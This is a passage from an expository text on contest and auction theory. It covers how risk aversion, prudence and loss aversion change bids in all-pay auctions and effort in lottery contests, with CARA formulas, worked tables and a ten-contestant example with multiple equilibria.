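average marginal utility = 1 − 2ε(v/2 − b),

expected marginal utility = 1 − 2ε(G(v)v − b).

Dividing the first by the second and dropping terms in ε² and higher powers removes b from the ratio:

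b'(v) ≈ vG'(v)·[1 + εv(2G(v) − 1)].

Risk aversion therefore makes the bid rise more slowly with v when the bidder's chance of winning is below one half, and faster when it is above. Fibich and colleagues obtain the same bids by perturbation, which starts from the known risk-neutral solution and calculates a small correction.

With two bidders and uniform values, G(v) = v, and integrating gives

b(v) ≈ v²/2 + ε(v⁴/2 − v³/3).

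The correction to the slope turns from negative to positive at v = 1/2, but the bid stays below the risk-neutral level until v = 2/3. The highest bid is 1/2 + ε/6. Fibich and colleagues compared the approximation with numerical solutions of the exact equation. The two were almost indistinguishable at ε = 0.25 and still agreed closely at ε = 0.5, the largest value for which this utility function increases all the way to a gain of 1.

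Since low bids fall and high bids rise, revenue could go either way. Fibich and colleagues show this with two bidders and F(v) = v^k. Averaging the correction over both bidders changes expected revenue by about

ε·k²(2 − k) / [(k + 1)(k + 2)(3k + 2)].

Revenue rises if k is below 2 and falls if k is above 2. In the uniform case, k = 1, it rises by ε/30 from a risk-neutral revenue of 1/3. At k = 4, it falls by about 0.076ε from a risk-neutral revenue of 0.711.

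The working paper *All-Pay Auctions with Weakly Risk-Averse Buyers* adds that an all-pay auction may earn more or less than a first-price auction. With two weakly risk-averse bidders and F(v) = v^k, the first-price auction earns more for every positive k, because the same approximation gives it a revenue gain of εk²/[(k + 1)³(k + 2)], which exceeds the all-pay change.

Fibich and colleagues also compare risk aversion with small differences between bidders' value distributions. Risk aversion of size ε changes the revenue gap between auction formats in proportion to ε, while a difference of size ε between the distributions changes it only in proportion to ε², so revenue equivalence is more sensitive to a little risk aversion than to a little asymmetry.

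### An explicit formula under CARA utility

CARA utility gives an exact formula, as it does in the first-price auction. A bidder pays b in every outcome, and under exponential utility a certain payment multiplies marginal utility by the same factor, e^(αb), in every outcome. Write δ(v) = 1 − e^(−αv). Then

u(v − b) − u(−b) = e^(αb)·δ(v)/α,

G(v)·u'(v − b) + (1 − G(v))·u'(−b) = e^(αb)·[1 − G(v)δ(v)].

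The factor e^(αb) cancels from the equilibrium condition, leaving a right-hand side that depends only on v:

b'(v) = (1/α)·G'(v)δ(v) / [1 − G(v)δ(v)].

No differential equation remains to solve, and integrating from the lowest value v₀ gives the bid:

b(v) = (1/α) ∫ᵥ₀ᵛ G'(s)δ(s) / [1 − G(s)δ(s)] ds.

This is an equilibrium because δ/(1 − Gδ) increases with δ, so no bidder gains by bidding as if they had a different value, just as in the first-price auction.

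To compare this with the earlier approximation, note that CARA utility is close to y − αy²/2 when α is small, so ε = α/2. For two uniform bidders, expanding the integrand in powers of α gives

b(v) ≈ v²/2 + α(v⁴/4 − v³/6),

which is the earlier formula with ε = α/2. The table gives exact bids for the same auction, calculated from the integral, with CARA bids in the first-price auction for comparison.

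| Value | All-pay, risk neutral | All-pay, α = 1 | All-pay, α = 5 | First-price, α = 1 | First-price, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.086 | 0.260 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.251 | 0.427 | 0.519 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.915 | 0.541 | 0.677 |

The approximation works well at α = 1, where it gives a top bid of 0.583, but it can be badly wrong at α = 5. For a bidder with value 0.8, it gives a bid of 0.405, above the risk-neutral bid of 0.320, while the exact bid is 0.251. The value above which risk aversion raises bids also increases, from 2/3 for weak risk aversion to about 0.72 at α = 1 and 0.92 at α = 5, so strongly risk-averse bidders bid aggressively only when they are very likely to win.

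Risk aversion can raise or lower revenue in an all-pay auction. It raised revenue in the two-bidder all-pay auctions that Bichler and colleagues solved numerically. Under CARA with uniform values, revenue also rises at first, from 0.333 under risk neutrality to 0.347 at α = 1 and 0.350 at α = 2, but it falls to 0.291 at α = 5 and tends to zero as α grows. A first-price auction with the same bidders earns 0.426 at α = 5.

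Adding bidders does not always help the seller when bidders are very risk averse. For large α, the CARA formula gives revenue of about 2/α with two bidders but 1.84/α with three. *Auctioning risk* (Klose and Schweinzer, 2019) describes an earlier finding by Cingottini and Menicucci that fits this calculation. When CARA bidders are highly risk averse, or very probably share one known value, the seller does best to admit only two bidders, chosen at random.

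### Mean-variance preferences

Klose and Schweinzer obtain an explicit formula by changing how bidders evaluate risk. Their bidders maximise the average payoff minus ν times its variance. In an all-pay auction, winning always leaves a bidder better off by exactly v than losing would, however much they bid. If they win with probability q, the variance is therefore q(1 − q)v², and the objective is

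qv − b − νq(1 − q)v².

The bid enters only as a certain cost. The condition for the best choice is

b'(v) = vG'(v)·[1 + νv(2G(v) − 1)],

which one can integrate directly for any distribution. It is the weak-risk-aversion formula with ν in place of ε, but here it is exact. Klose and Schweinzer assume values between 0 and 1 and ν of at most 1/2, which ensures that bids rise with value and that no bidder gains by deviating.

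The variance is greatest at q = 1/2, so bidders dislike having an even chance and prefer to be nearly sure of losing or nearly sure of winning. This again lowers low bids and raises high ones. For n bidders with uniform values,

b(v) = (n − 1)vⁿ/n + ν[(n − 1)v²ⁿ/n − (n − 1)vⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)].

The bid rises above the risk-neutral level at v = 2/3 with two bidders and at about 0.87 with three. Variance aversion increases revenue with two bidders and reduces it with three or more: at ν = 1/2, revenue goes from 0.333 to 0.350 with two bidders and from 0.500 to 0.493 with three. As the number of bidders grows, revenue approaches 1 − ν/2, so the seller never collects the full value of the prize.

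Klose and Schweinzer present mean-variance preferences as a close approximation to expected utility for many concave utility functions. In this auction, the approximation is reliable only when risk aversion is weak. Under mean-variance preferences, the value at which bids pass the risk-neutral level does not depend on ν, but under CARA it rises with α. Variance weights gains and losses of the same size equally, whereas a CARA bidder dislikes a rare large loss more than a missed gain of the same size.

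### When everyone knows what the prize is worth

Suppose now that all n bidders value the prize at the same known amount v. They cannot all follow a predictable bidding rule, because a rival could bid slightly more and win, so in equilibrium they randomise. These random strategies are easier to calculate than a predictable rule, although they look harder to describe.

Consider the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone randomises over all bids between 0 and v. A bid of v wins for certain and leaves a payoff of zero. Every other bid in the range must be equally attractive, so a bid of x must win with a probability K(x) such that

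K(x)·u(v − x) + [1 − K(x)]·u(−x) = 0.

Solving for K gives

K(x) = −u(−x) / [u(v − x) − u(−x)].

A bid of x wins if all n − 1 rivals bid less, so for it to win with probability K(x), each bidder's bids must have the distribution K(x)^(1/(n−1)). With private values, the equilibrium condition links the bid at a given value to the slope of the bidding rule. Here, each x has its own algebraic condition, so the bid distribution has an explicit formula for any increasing u. *Heterogeneous Risk/Loss Aversion in Complete Information All-pay Auctions* (Chen, Ong and Segev, 2017) uses this approach for any number of bidders, including bidders with different utility functions.

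For example, suppose v = 1 and bidders have square-root utility over total wealth, with starting wealth of 1. A bid of 0.5 must win with probability 0.566, compared with 0.5 under risk neutrality, because risk-averse bidders need better odds to make the same bid. When all bidders are equally risk averse, each gets these odds only if the rivals bid less, so bids fall throughout the range.

Risk-neutral bidders together spend the whole value of the prize on average. Chen and colleagues calculate that three CARA bidders competing for a prize worth 1 spend a total of 0.812 at α = 1, 0.357 at α = 5 and 0.184 at α = 10. They credit Hillman and Samet's 1987 study with the earlier finding that symmetric risk-averse bidders spend less than the prize is worth.

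This also explains why revenue falls for large k in the private-value example. As k grows, both bidders' values concentrate near 1, so the auction more closely resembles one with a known prize of 1. With u(y) = y − εy², the private-value formula in this limit and the known-value formula both give total spending of about 1 − ε/3.

With more than two bidders, there are other equilibria in which some bidders stay out or never make small positive bids. *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information* (1995) shows that identical bidders can have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria even in the standard model, which has no risk aversion.

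### Bidders with different attitudes to risk

Surprisingly, the less risk-averse of two bidders can bid less on average in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose both value the prize at 1 and have CARA utility, one with α = 2 and the other with α = 1. Each bidder's odds of winning depend on how the other bids, so each must bid in a way that keeps the other indifferent between bids. The bidder with α = 2 requires better odds at any given bid, so the bidder with α = 1 must bid less.

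On average, the bidder with α = 2 bids 0.418 and the bidder with α = 1 bids 0.343. The more risk-averse bidder also wins 58% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of bidders who can be ranked by risk aversion. Among those who randomise over the full range, the more risk-averse bid more on average. If one of them becomes more risk averse, their average bid rises and everyone else's falls, provided the same bidders remain active. Total spending falls if that bidder is already sufficiently risk averse compared with the others. For example, with three CARA bidders whose α values are 2, 1 and 1/2, raising the highest α to 3 lowers total spending from 0.779 to 0.723.

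If bidders differ too much in risk aversion, they cannot all stay active over the full range. With α values of 10, 2 and 1, the formulas for three active bidders would require a probability above 1. There is an equilibrium in which the most risk-averse bidder stays out and the other two compete. But the excluded bidder need not be the most risk averse. With α values of 2, 1 and 1/2, one equilibrium excludes only the middle bidder.

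Chen and colleagues suggest that these results could help explain why women enter some competitions less often than men but often do well when they enter, since many studies find women more risk averse on average. They do not test this explanation. The model also has several equilibria, so it cannot by itself predict who will enter.

Differences in risk aversion also matter when values are private. Parreiras and Rubinchik (2010), in *Contests with three or more heterogeneous agents*, allow contestants to differ in their risk attitudes and distributions of values. Some contestants may drop out whatever their value, and others may use "all-or-nothing" strategies, in which effort jumps as their value rises. Kesselheim and Kodric's example of an inefficient all-pay auction is an extreme case of dropping out.

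Klose and Schweinzer find explicit bidding rules for two bidders with uniform values, one risk neutral and the other averse to variance. They check numerically that these rules form an equilibrium. The variance-averse bidder always bids more than the risk-neutral bidder would with the same positive value.

A risk-averse bidder can earn a higher average profit than a risk-neutral opponent. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, computed the equilibrium between one risk-neutral and one mildly risk-averse bidder with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 100. The risk-averse bidder earned 16.5 on average and the risk-neutral bidder 14.6. If both had been risk-neutral, each would have earned 16.6, so risk aversion put the bidder ahead of its opponent without raising its own profit.

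### Loss aversion and the choice of prizes

Loss aversion means that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, measured from some reference point. Chen and colleagues take a payoff of zero as the reference point, which only changes u in the formula for K. If a loss of 1 hurts λ times as much as a gain of 1 pleases, then

K(x) = λx / (v − x + λx).

With v = 1 and λ = 2, a bid of 0.5 must win two-thirds of the time.

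Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, use a reference point that depends on what contestants expect. Someone who expects to win with probability P is disappointed by losing, and more so the larger P is. If the prize is worth d, a contestant who spends x gets

Pd − θP(1 − P)d − x,

where θ measures the strength of loss aversion.

This resembles the mean-variance objective, but the penalty is proportional to d, not d². Doubling the prize and the spending therefore leaves the contestant's choices unchanged. Money has constant marginal value, and spending causes no disappointment because it is certain. Under concave utility, by contrast, spending makes each remaining unit of money more valuable to the loser.

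Strong loss aversion, like an aversion to standard deviation, can make people refuse a free lottery ticket, which no increasing utility function over money can do. If θ = 2, a ticket with any positive chance of winning below one-half has negative value, because the expected disappointment outweighs the expected prize. Mean-variance preferences can also make people refuse a free ticket when νv exceeds 1, but Klose and Schweinzer's limit on ν rules this out.

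If θ is at most 1, the equilibrium remains explicit. Two contestants competing for a single prize of 1 randomise their spending with a distribution H that satisfies

(1 − θ)H(x) + θH(x)² = x,

a quadratic equation for H(x). Each spends 1/2 − θ/6 on average, so loss aversion reduces spending.

Ryvkin and Wu ask how a manager should divide a fixed prize budget among n identical contestants. The manager knows that the cost of effort is convex and that effort meets a minimum standard of overall productivity, but not the exact cost function. The manager wants to maximise average effort under the least favourable cost function.

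The best scheme gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who finishes last. If θ is at most 1, the last-placed contestant gets nothing. If θ is larger, they get a consolation prize. With m = (θ − 1)²/(4θ) and a budget of 1, the prizes are

- (1 + m)/(n − 1 + nm) for each of the top n − 1 places;
- m/(n − 1 + nm) for last place.

With three contestants and θ = 2, the top two prizes are about 0.474 each and the last prize is about 0.053. Raising the bottom prize makes people more willing to enter and narrows the gap that causes disappointment, but weakens the incentive to work harder.

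The manager does not aim for full participation. When θ exceeds 1, each contestant enters with probability

[(θ + 1)/(2θ)]^(1/(n−1)),

which is about 87% in this example and falls as loss aversion rises. The guaranteed effort falls too, despite the larger consolation prize.

Strong loss aversion can produce several symmetric equilibria, some with gaps in spending or groups of contestants who spend the same amount. Ryvkin and Wu base the guarantee on each prize scheme's most productive symmetric equilibrium, so a manager whose contestants settle on another equilibrium could get less effort than guaranteed.

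## How risk aversion changes effort in lottery contests

In a lottery contest, a little extra effort only shifts the odds of winning, so contestants don't need to randomise, as bidders must in an all-pay auction for a prize of known value. If the contestants are identical, the symmetric equilibrium is a single effort level x that each of them exerts.

### The condition for equilibrium effort

A contestant who exerts effort x when total effort is X wins the prize R with probability p = x/X. Their expected utility is

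p·u(R − x) + (1 − p)·u(−x).

One more unit of effort raises p at the rate (1 − p)/X, so the best effort satisfies

[(1 − p)/X]·[u(R − x) − u(−x)] = p·u'(R − x) + (1 − p)·u'(−x).

The left side is the benefit of winning more often, and the right side is the expected marginal utility of money, as in the all-pay auction. Cornes and Hartley prove that for any increasing, concave u, expected utility has a single peak in a contestant's own effort, so this condition identifies the best reply. They also prove that identical contestants have exactly one symmetric equilibrium, though there may also be asymmetric ones.

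In the symmetric equilibrium, p = 1/n and X = nx. Rewriting the utility difference as R times an average marginal utility then gives

x = [(n − 1)R/n²] × (average marginal utility between −x and R − x) / (expected marginal utility).

The first factor is the risk-neutral effort. The second is the same ratio that determined bids in the all-pay auction. Risk aversion lowers effort whenever this ratio is below 1.

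The same two forces act on this ratio. Effort makes losing less likely, which Sahm calls the self-protection effect. But it also leaves a loser worse off, which Sahm calls the gambling effect because a contestant who dislikes risk buys fewer lottery tickets.

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, show that risk aversion can either raise or lower effort. At the risk-neutral optimum, a little more effort leaves the average payoff unchanged, so a risk-averse contestant cares only about how it changes the risk. The extra effort moves some probability from the bad outcome to the good one, which narrows the spread of payoffs, but it also makes the bad outcome worse.

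They contrast this with spending that makes the prize larger, such as lobbying for a licence to carry wider privileges. Suppose a contestant's chance of winning is fixed at p, and one more unit of spending raises the prize by R'. A risk-neutral contestant spends until pR' = 1. A risk-averse one spends until pR' times a winner's marginal utility equals expected marginal utility. Expected marginal utility exceeds a winner's, so pR' is greater than 1 at that point, and with diminishing returns this means the contestant stops sooner. Risk aversion always reduces this kind of spending because the larger prize helps only if the contestant wins, when they are already better off.

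### Two contestants

With two contestants, each wins half the time, so expected marginal utility is the average of u'(−x) and u'(R − x). Whether risk aversion raises or lowers effort then depends on how this average compares with the average of u' over the interval from −x to R − x.

If marginal utility is linear in money, the two averages are equal and effort is R/4. If it is convex, the straight line joining the end points of its graph lies above the curve, so the end points have the higher average, the ratio is below 1, and effort is below R/4. Convex marginal utility is the definition of prudence, so risk aversion lowers effort if contestants are prudent. If marginal utility is concave throughout, risk aversion raises effort above R/4.

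Sahm credits this result to a 1991 paper by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt. Cornes and Hartley note that the paper was written before economists used the word "prudence" for the condition. The comparison of averages comes from work by Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier on how much people spend to prevent accidents, a similar decision without rivals.

Quadratic utility has linear marginal utility, so effort is exactly R/4 however strongly the contestants dislike risk. Sahm explains that a person with quadratic utility cares only about the mean and variance of their payoff. The variance here is p(1 − p)R², which peaks at p = 1/2, so a small change in p from that point has no first-order effect on it. The contestant therefore faces the same trade-off as under risk neutrality.

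A prudent contestant has a further reason to hold back, because effort lowers the wealth at which they face the gamble.

Effort rises, for example, when R = 1 and u'(y) = 4 − (1 + y)². Marginal utility falls at an increasing rate, so the contestants are risk averse but the opposite of prudent. Equilibrium effort is 0.269, compared with 0.25 under risk neutrality.

### More than two contestants

With more than two contestants, each loses more often than they win, so expected marginal utility puts more weight on u'(−x), the higher of the two end points. It is therefore at least the plain average of the end points, which exceeds the average along the curve if contestants are prudent. Prudent contestants therefore again exert less effort than risk-neutral ones.

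Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, attribute this n-player theorem to a 2010 paper by Nicolas Treich. The theorem extends beyond the lottery rule to any contest in which the chance of winning is a smooth, symmetric function of everyone's efforts, extra effort has diminishing returns, and rivals' efforts do not increase those returns. Even if there are several symmetric equilibria under risk aversion, the proof shows that effort in each is lower than in the single risk-neutral one.

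With three or more contestants and equal odds, prudence is no longer necessary for risk aversion to lower effort. Each contestant's probability of winning, p, is below 1/2, so extra effort brings the contest closer to an even gamble and raises the variance. Quadratic utility, which has no prudence, therefore lowers effort too. In Cornes and Hartley's example of ten contestants with utility y − 0.45y² competing for a prize of 1, each exerts 0.056 in the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 0.09 under risk neutrality.

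The theorem also extends to contestants who differ from one another. If all are prudent and none has more than a 1/2 chance of winning, total lobbying effort is no higher than among risk-neutral contestants. The limit of 1/2 matters because a strong favourite usually wins, and a winner misses the money spent on effort less than a loser does.

### Comparing two groups of risk-averse contestants

These theorems compare risk-averse contestants with risk-neutral ones. Comparing mildly and strongly risk-averse contestants requires a condition on how prudence differs between the two groups.

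Let one pair of contestants have utility u and a more risk-averse pair have φ(u), with φ increasing and concave. Sahm proves that the second pair exerts less effort if φ also has a positive third derivative. The proof compares how φ changes the benefit and the cost of effort:

- The benefit depends on the utility difference between winning and losing. Applying φ multiplies it by the average slope of φ between the two utility levels.
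- The cost is the average of the two marginal utilities. Applying φ multiplies each one by the slope of φ at that point. The slope is greater after losing, where marginal utility is also greater, so the cost grows by at least the plain average of the two slopes.
- Because the slope of φ is convex, the plain average of its end points exceeds its average in between. The cost therefore grows by more than the benefit, and effort falls.

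This holds if the second pair is more prudent than the first, in the sense given by φ, even if neither pair is prudent.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for n contestants. They assume that the more risk-averse utility function equals a positive multiple of the less risk-averse one plus a decreasing, concave function with a non-negative third derivative. They also assume that the net marginal benefit of effort falls as everyone's effort rises.

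Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Under CARA, φ has a positive third derivative only if the higher α is more than double the lower one. With R = 1, an increase in α from 1 to 1.5 meets neither condition, yet each of two contestants still cuts their effort from 0.231 to 0.212.

The same idea applies within a contest between two people who differ in risk aversion. In Sahm's quadratic example, the risk-averse contestant and the risk-neutral one exert the same effort. Sahm proves that efforts can never be equal if one contestant's utility is φ of the other's and φ has a positive third derivative. If the more risk-averse contestant exerts less effort in one such contest, as happens under CARA, that ranking cannot reverse as the prize, wealth or utility functions change gradually, because efforts would first have to become equal. This requires that φ's third derivative stays positive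 and that the equilibrium stays unique and moves continuously. The ranking therefore holds over a connected range of contests, but the argument does not establish how wide that range is.

A less risk-averse contestant can therefore make up for lower ability, which is a problem for organisations that use contests to pick the best candidate. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) predicts that if the prize is large enough, a less able but less risk-averse contestant can win at least half the time.

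### An explicit formula under CARA utility

Under CARA, the cost of effort factors out of expected utility, much as the bid did in the all-pay auction. With δ = 1 − e^(−αR), expected utility is

[1 − e^(αx)(1 − pδ)]/α,

and the certainty equivalent is

−x − (1/α) ln(1 − pδ).

For a given chance of winning p, each unit of effort lowers the certainty equivalent by exactly one unit. Risk aversion affects only the value of that chance, which does not depend on how much effort the contestant has already exerted.

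Setting the derivative with respect to effort to zero gives X = δ(1 − p)/[α(1 − pδ)]. Substituting p = 1/n and X = nx gives

x = (n − 1)δ / [αn(n − δ)].

As α approaches zero, δ/α approaches R and the formula becomes (n − 1)R/n², the risk-neutral effort. *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) derives each contestant's share of total effort as an explicit function of the total. Setting that share to 1/n gives the same formula for positive α. The paper also proves that the contest has only one equilibrium, even if contestants differ in α.

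For a prize of 1, total effort is as follows.

| Number of contestants | Risk neutral | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.381 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.199 |

At α = 1, each of two contestants exerts 0.231 instead of 0.25, a drop of 8%, while total effort among ten drops by a third. The gap is proportionally larger when risk aversion is mild. At α = 0.1, total effort falls by less than 0.1% with two contestants and by about 4% with ten. For small α, the ratio in the equilibrium condition is roughly 1 − αR(1/2 − 1/n), and the term in α disappears when n = 2. Only the effect of prudence, about α²R²/12, then remains, so the effects of mild risk aversion are hard to detect in a two-player contest.

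Assuming CARA also rules out the rise in effort that Konrad and Schlesinger found possible, because CARA implies prudence. Cornes and Hartley choose it partly to avoid such anomalies, including cases in which adding identical contestants reduces total spending. Under CARA, an extra identical contestant always increases total spending, although the increase is tiny at α = 5.

Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), wealth has no effect on effort. For other utility functions, Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, identify two opposing effects. A richer contestant loses less utility by spending a unit of money, but also gains less utility from the prize. They conclude that which effect is larger depends strongly on the type of contest, and they reject the general claim that the rich lobby more. With two contestants and square-root utility over total wealth, effort rises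 from 0.239R when wealth equals the prize R to almost exactly 0.25R when wealth is 10R.

### Other cases that can be solved

CARA is the standard solvable case, but quadratic utility also gives an explicit answer, because the equilibrium condition is then a quadratic equation in x. So does the simple form of loss aversion used for the all-pay auction, where λ is the weight on losses. With u(R − x) = R − x and u(−x) = −λx, the condition gives

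x = (n − 1)R / [2n − 1 + (n − 1)²λ].

With λ = 2 and R = 1, two contestants exert 0.2 each, and ten exert 0.497 in total. Loss aversion can therefore have a large effect even when the utility of gains is linear. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox*, argue that loss aversion significantly reduces the share of a prize that contestants use up competing for it.

For most other utility functions, x has no explicit formula. But a computer can quickly find it to any accuracy, because a symmetric contest without private information requires solving one equation for one number rather than a differential equation for a whole bidding rule.

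Concave utility is harder to analyze when a contest has several parts. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) studies two risk-neutral players who compete in several battles for a prize that depends on how many each wins. The marginal prize from winning a battle multiplies the effect of effort on the odds. Because this marginal prize is the same for both players, it cancels in the ratio of their efforts, which in every battle equals the inverse ratio of their unit costs. With concave utility, the value of winning a battle would also depend on a player's total spending and winnings elsewhere, and would generally differ between the players.

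### Risky prizes

Contestants may be uncertain about the prize's value as well as who will win it. The winner of a licence or a research race, for example, may not know what the prize is worth until later. By Treich's second theorem, as Liu and colleagues report it, risk-averse and prudent contestants exert less effort for a risky prize than for a certain prize with the same average value, provided the symmetric equilibrium is unique. As with risky objects in first-price auctions, risk lowers the benefit of effort and prudence raises its cost.

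Under CARA, the formula also covers a random prize if R is replaced by the prize's certainty equivalent. For example, if α = 1 and the prize is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the certainty equivalent is about 0.88. Each of two contestants then exerts effort of 0.207, compared with 0.231 for a certain prize of 1.

Some contests divide the prize instead of giving it all to one winner. Firms competing for free pollution permits, for example, may each get a share, and nobody yet knows the permits' future price. Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016), in *Risky Rents*, study this case, in which a contestant's share equals x/X and risk comes only from the prize's value V. The symmetric equilibrium satisfies

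x = [(n − 1)/n²] · E[V·u'(V/n − x)] / E[u'(V/n − x)].

The last fraction is a weighted average of V, with marginal utility as the weight. Risk-averse contestants put more weight on outcomes in which the prize is small, so the weighted average is below E[V] and effort is below the risk-neutral level. The argument does not involve prudence. If V is certain, the fraction equals V for any utility function, so risk aversion has no effect. Skaperdas and Gan (1995) likewise find, in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, that attitudes to risk do not affect the outcome when contestants share the prize according to their efforts.

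Guigou and colleagues also prove that effort falls when contestants become more risk averse in the Arrow-Pratt sense, as long as the symmetric equilibrium is unique. They compare this to an investor who becomes more cautious and moves money out of stocks, since a larger share of a risky prize is also a risky asset.

Making an already risky prize riskier has two opposing effects on effort. Risk aversion reduces effort, but prudence gives a contestant an extra incentive to secure a larger share of the prize. Effort still falls if relative prudence, −y·u'''(y)/u''(y), lies between 0 and 2. For CRRA utility, relative prudence is 1 + r, so effort falls if r is below 1.

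### When contestants pay before the contest or only after winning

Prudence matters in the basic model because effort reduces the wealth a contestant has when facing the gamble. In many contests, the effort comes long before the outcome. Athletes train for months before a competition, and companies pay for research years before anyone gets a patent.

Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, separates the two dates. A contestant with wealth w₀ now and w₁ later chooses x to maximise

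u(w₀ − x) + p·u(w₁ + R) + (1 − p)·u(w₁),

leaving out any discounting of the future. The best effort satisfies

p'·[u(w₁ + R) − u(w₁)] = u'(w₀ − x),

where p' is the rate at which effort raises the chance of winning. A risk-neutral contestant would set p'R = 1. The bracket is R times the average marginal utility between w₁ and w₁ + R. If w₀ is no larger than w₁, a contestant is poorer when paying for effort than at any later point, so marginal utility is highest at that time. Then p'R must exceed 1, and effort is lower than under risk neutrality. Greater risk aversion reduces it further, and the symmetric equilibrium is always unique. None of this requires prudence.

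Concave utility makes people want to spread consumption evenly over time, so risk aversion is not the only influence on effort. The model has no saving or borrowing, so effort is the only way to give up money now for a chance of more later. With two contestants, R = 1, CARA utility with α = 1 and equal wealth in both periods, effort is 0.138. If first-period wealth is higher by 1, effort rises to 0.314, which is more than a risk-neutral contestant would exert, so Menegatti's condition on wealth is essential.

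In this model, risk aversion is enough for a risky prize to lower effort, since the risk affects only the benefit of winning. But if wealth in the second period is risky whether or not the contestant wins, prudent contestants increase their effort, for the same reason they would save more. Menegatti also finds that higher wealth in the first period raises effort, and suggests this could explain why firms often start lobbying only after they become successful.

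Payment can also depend on winning. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new professional golfer whose sponsor covers all expenses in return for a share of any prize money. If losers pay nothing and the winner pays x, the symmetric condition becomes

x = [(n − 1)/n] · u(R − x)/u'(R − x).

When the loser's payoff does not depend on effort, spending more does not make the worst outcome worse, so only the self-protection effect is left. The equilibrium condition then contains the ratio u/u' from the first-price auction, and risk aversion raises it for the same reason. With two contestants and a prize of 1, effort rises from 1/3 under risk neutrality to 1/2 with square-root utility. A risky prize still reduces effort if contestants are prudent. Skaperdas and Gan likewise find that the more risk-averse of two contestants is more likely to win under limited liability, which limits how much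 a contestant can lose.

The table compares these arrangements for two contestants and a prize worth 1 on average. The risk-averse figures use CARA utility with α = 1, and each risky prize is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability.

| Contest | Effort, risk neutral | Effort, risk averse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays, certain prize | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Everyone pays, risky prize | 0.250 | 0.207 |
| Contestants share a risky prize | 0.250 | 0.219 |
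| Everyone pays one period earlier, equal wealth | 0.250 | 0.138 |
| Only the winner pays, certain prize | 0.333 | 0.406 |

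## Why risk-averse contestants can have several equilibria

A lottery contest with risk-neutral contestants has exactly one equilibrium, even if some contestants turn effort into winning chances more effectively than others. *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Pure Nash Equilibrium in Rent-Seeking Games* (Szidarovszky and Okuguchi, 1997) proves this for contests in which effort never has increasing returns. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) notes that letting contestants randomise adds no equilibria. That paper states the result for "concave utility", which there refers to convex costs of effort. If utility is concave in money, there can be several equilibria.

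### Ten identical contestants

Cornes and Hartley's counterexample has ten contestants, a prize of R = 1 and utility u(c) = c − 0.45c². In one equilibrium, each contestant spends 0.0563. There is also an equilibrium for every group of three contestants, in which those three spend 0.184 each and the other seven spend nothing.

Both kinds satisfy the condition for the best effort from the lottery model. For a contestant who spends x and wins with chance p = x/X, the utility difference between winning and losing is 0.55 + 0.9x, and expected marginal utility is 1 + 0.9x − 0.9p. An active contestant must therefore have

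[(1 − p)/X]·(0.55 + 0.9x) = 1 + 0.9x − 0.9p.

For an inactive contestant, x and p are zero, and the left side must be no larger than the right.

| | All ten active | One of three active | One of seven inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own effort | 0.0563 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Total effort | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Gain in winning chance per unit of effort | 1.599 | 1.210 | 1.815 |
| Utility difference between winning and losing | 0.601 | 0.715 | 0.550 |
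| Marginal benefit of effort | 0.961 | 0.865 | 0.998 |
| Marginal cost of effort | 0.961 | 0.865 | 1.000 |

The seven only narrowly prefer to stay out, since a first unit of effort would bring them 0.998 and cost them 1. Expected utility has a single peak in a contestant's own effort, so if a little effort lowers it, more effort does too.

Risk-neutral contestants could not sustain this arrangement. Their marginal benefit is (1 − p)/X when R = 1, and their marginal cost is always 1. If the two are equal for an active contestant, an identical outsider with p = 0 has a marginal benefit above 1 and enters. In the risk-averse contest, the three active contestants have a lower marginal cost than the outsiders because they win a third of the time, and an extra unit of money is worth only 0.27 to a winner, compared with 1 to an outsider. They also have more to gain from winning, because losing leaves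 them 0.184 poorer than an outsider.

The variance of the payoff, p(1 − p), shows the same asymmetry. It rises with p at the rate 1 − 2p, so outsiders, who start with no chance of winning, take on the most variance for a given small increase in p. They take on three times as much as a contestant who already wins a third of the time.

Any group of three or more active contestants can keep the others out, which gives 968 equilibria if each possible group is counted separately. Two are not enough, because they would spend 0.25 each, and a third would enter because their total effort of 0.5 would be below 0.55. There are also equilibria in which the active contestants spend unequal amounts.

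The contestants' expected utility depends heavily on which equilibrium they play. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all ten take part, it is 0.0024 for each of them. With three active, it is 0.0396 for those three and zero for the others. If a fair draw chose the three, each of the ten would have an expected utility of 0.0119 before the draw, about five times the symmetric payoff. Cornes and Hartley therefore say that anyone who singles out the symmetric equilibrium must justify that choice.

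For total effort, the choice hardly matters. In every equilibrium of this contest, whoever is active, the total lies between 0.55 and 0.566.

### One equation in total effort

Finding an equilibrium among ten contestants normally means solving ten best-reply conditions together. Cornes and Hartley use what they call the share method, which works because rivals affect a contestant only through the total they spend. For a given total X spent by all contestants, the method finds any share p of X that would make a contestant's spending a best reply to the rest. The shares must add up to 1 in equilibrium, so X is the only unknown.

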